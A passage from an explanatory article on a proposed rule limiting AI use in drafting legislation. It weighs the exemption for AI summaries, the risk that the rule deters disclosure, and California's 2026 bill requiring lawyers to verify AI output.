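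The proposal wouldn't restrict AI summaries. Krell said AI can be "incredibly helpful" for "comparing laws, and summarizing laws", and wants to allow it as a research tool. Yet a summary can influence a legislator's decision as much as a draft can. If most of the Assembly voted for a bill after reading the same AI summary, which wrongly described an exemption, the law would probably stand because people had cast every vote. A law that AI drafted and lawyers then checked line by line might face a challenge. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such limits need to be precise about what people can't use and who can't use it.

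The threat of invalidation could also discourage offices from disclosing their use of AI. Disclosure would give the law's opponents evidence for a lawsuit, and an office that said nothing would probably be safe.

California's legislature has passed a more direct rule for lawyers. The 2026 bill would require them to take "reasonable steps" to verify anything they produce with AI, including case citations, and to correct false output, according to California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). A similar duty for legislative staff could address all four failures, but only if "reasonable steps" included reading the amended law, since Moss's aide could otherwise comply by opening two links.
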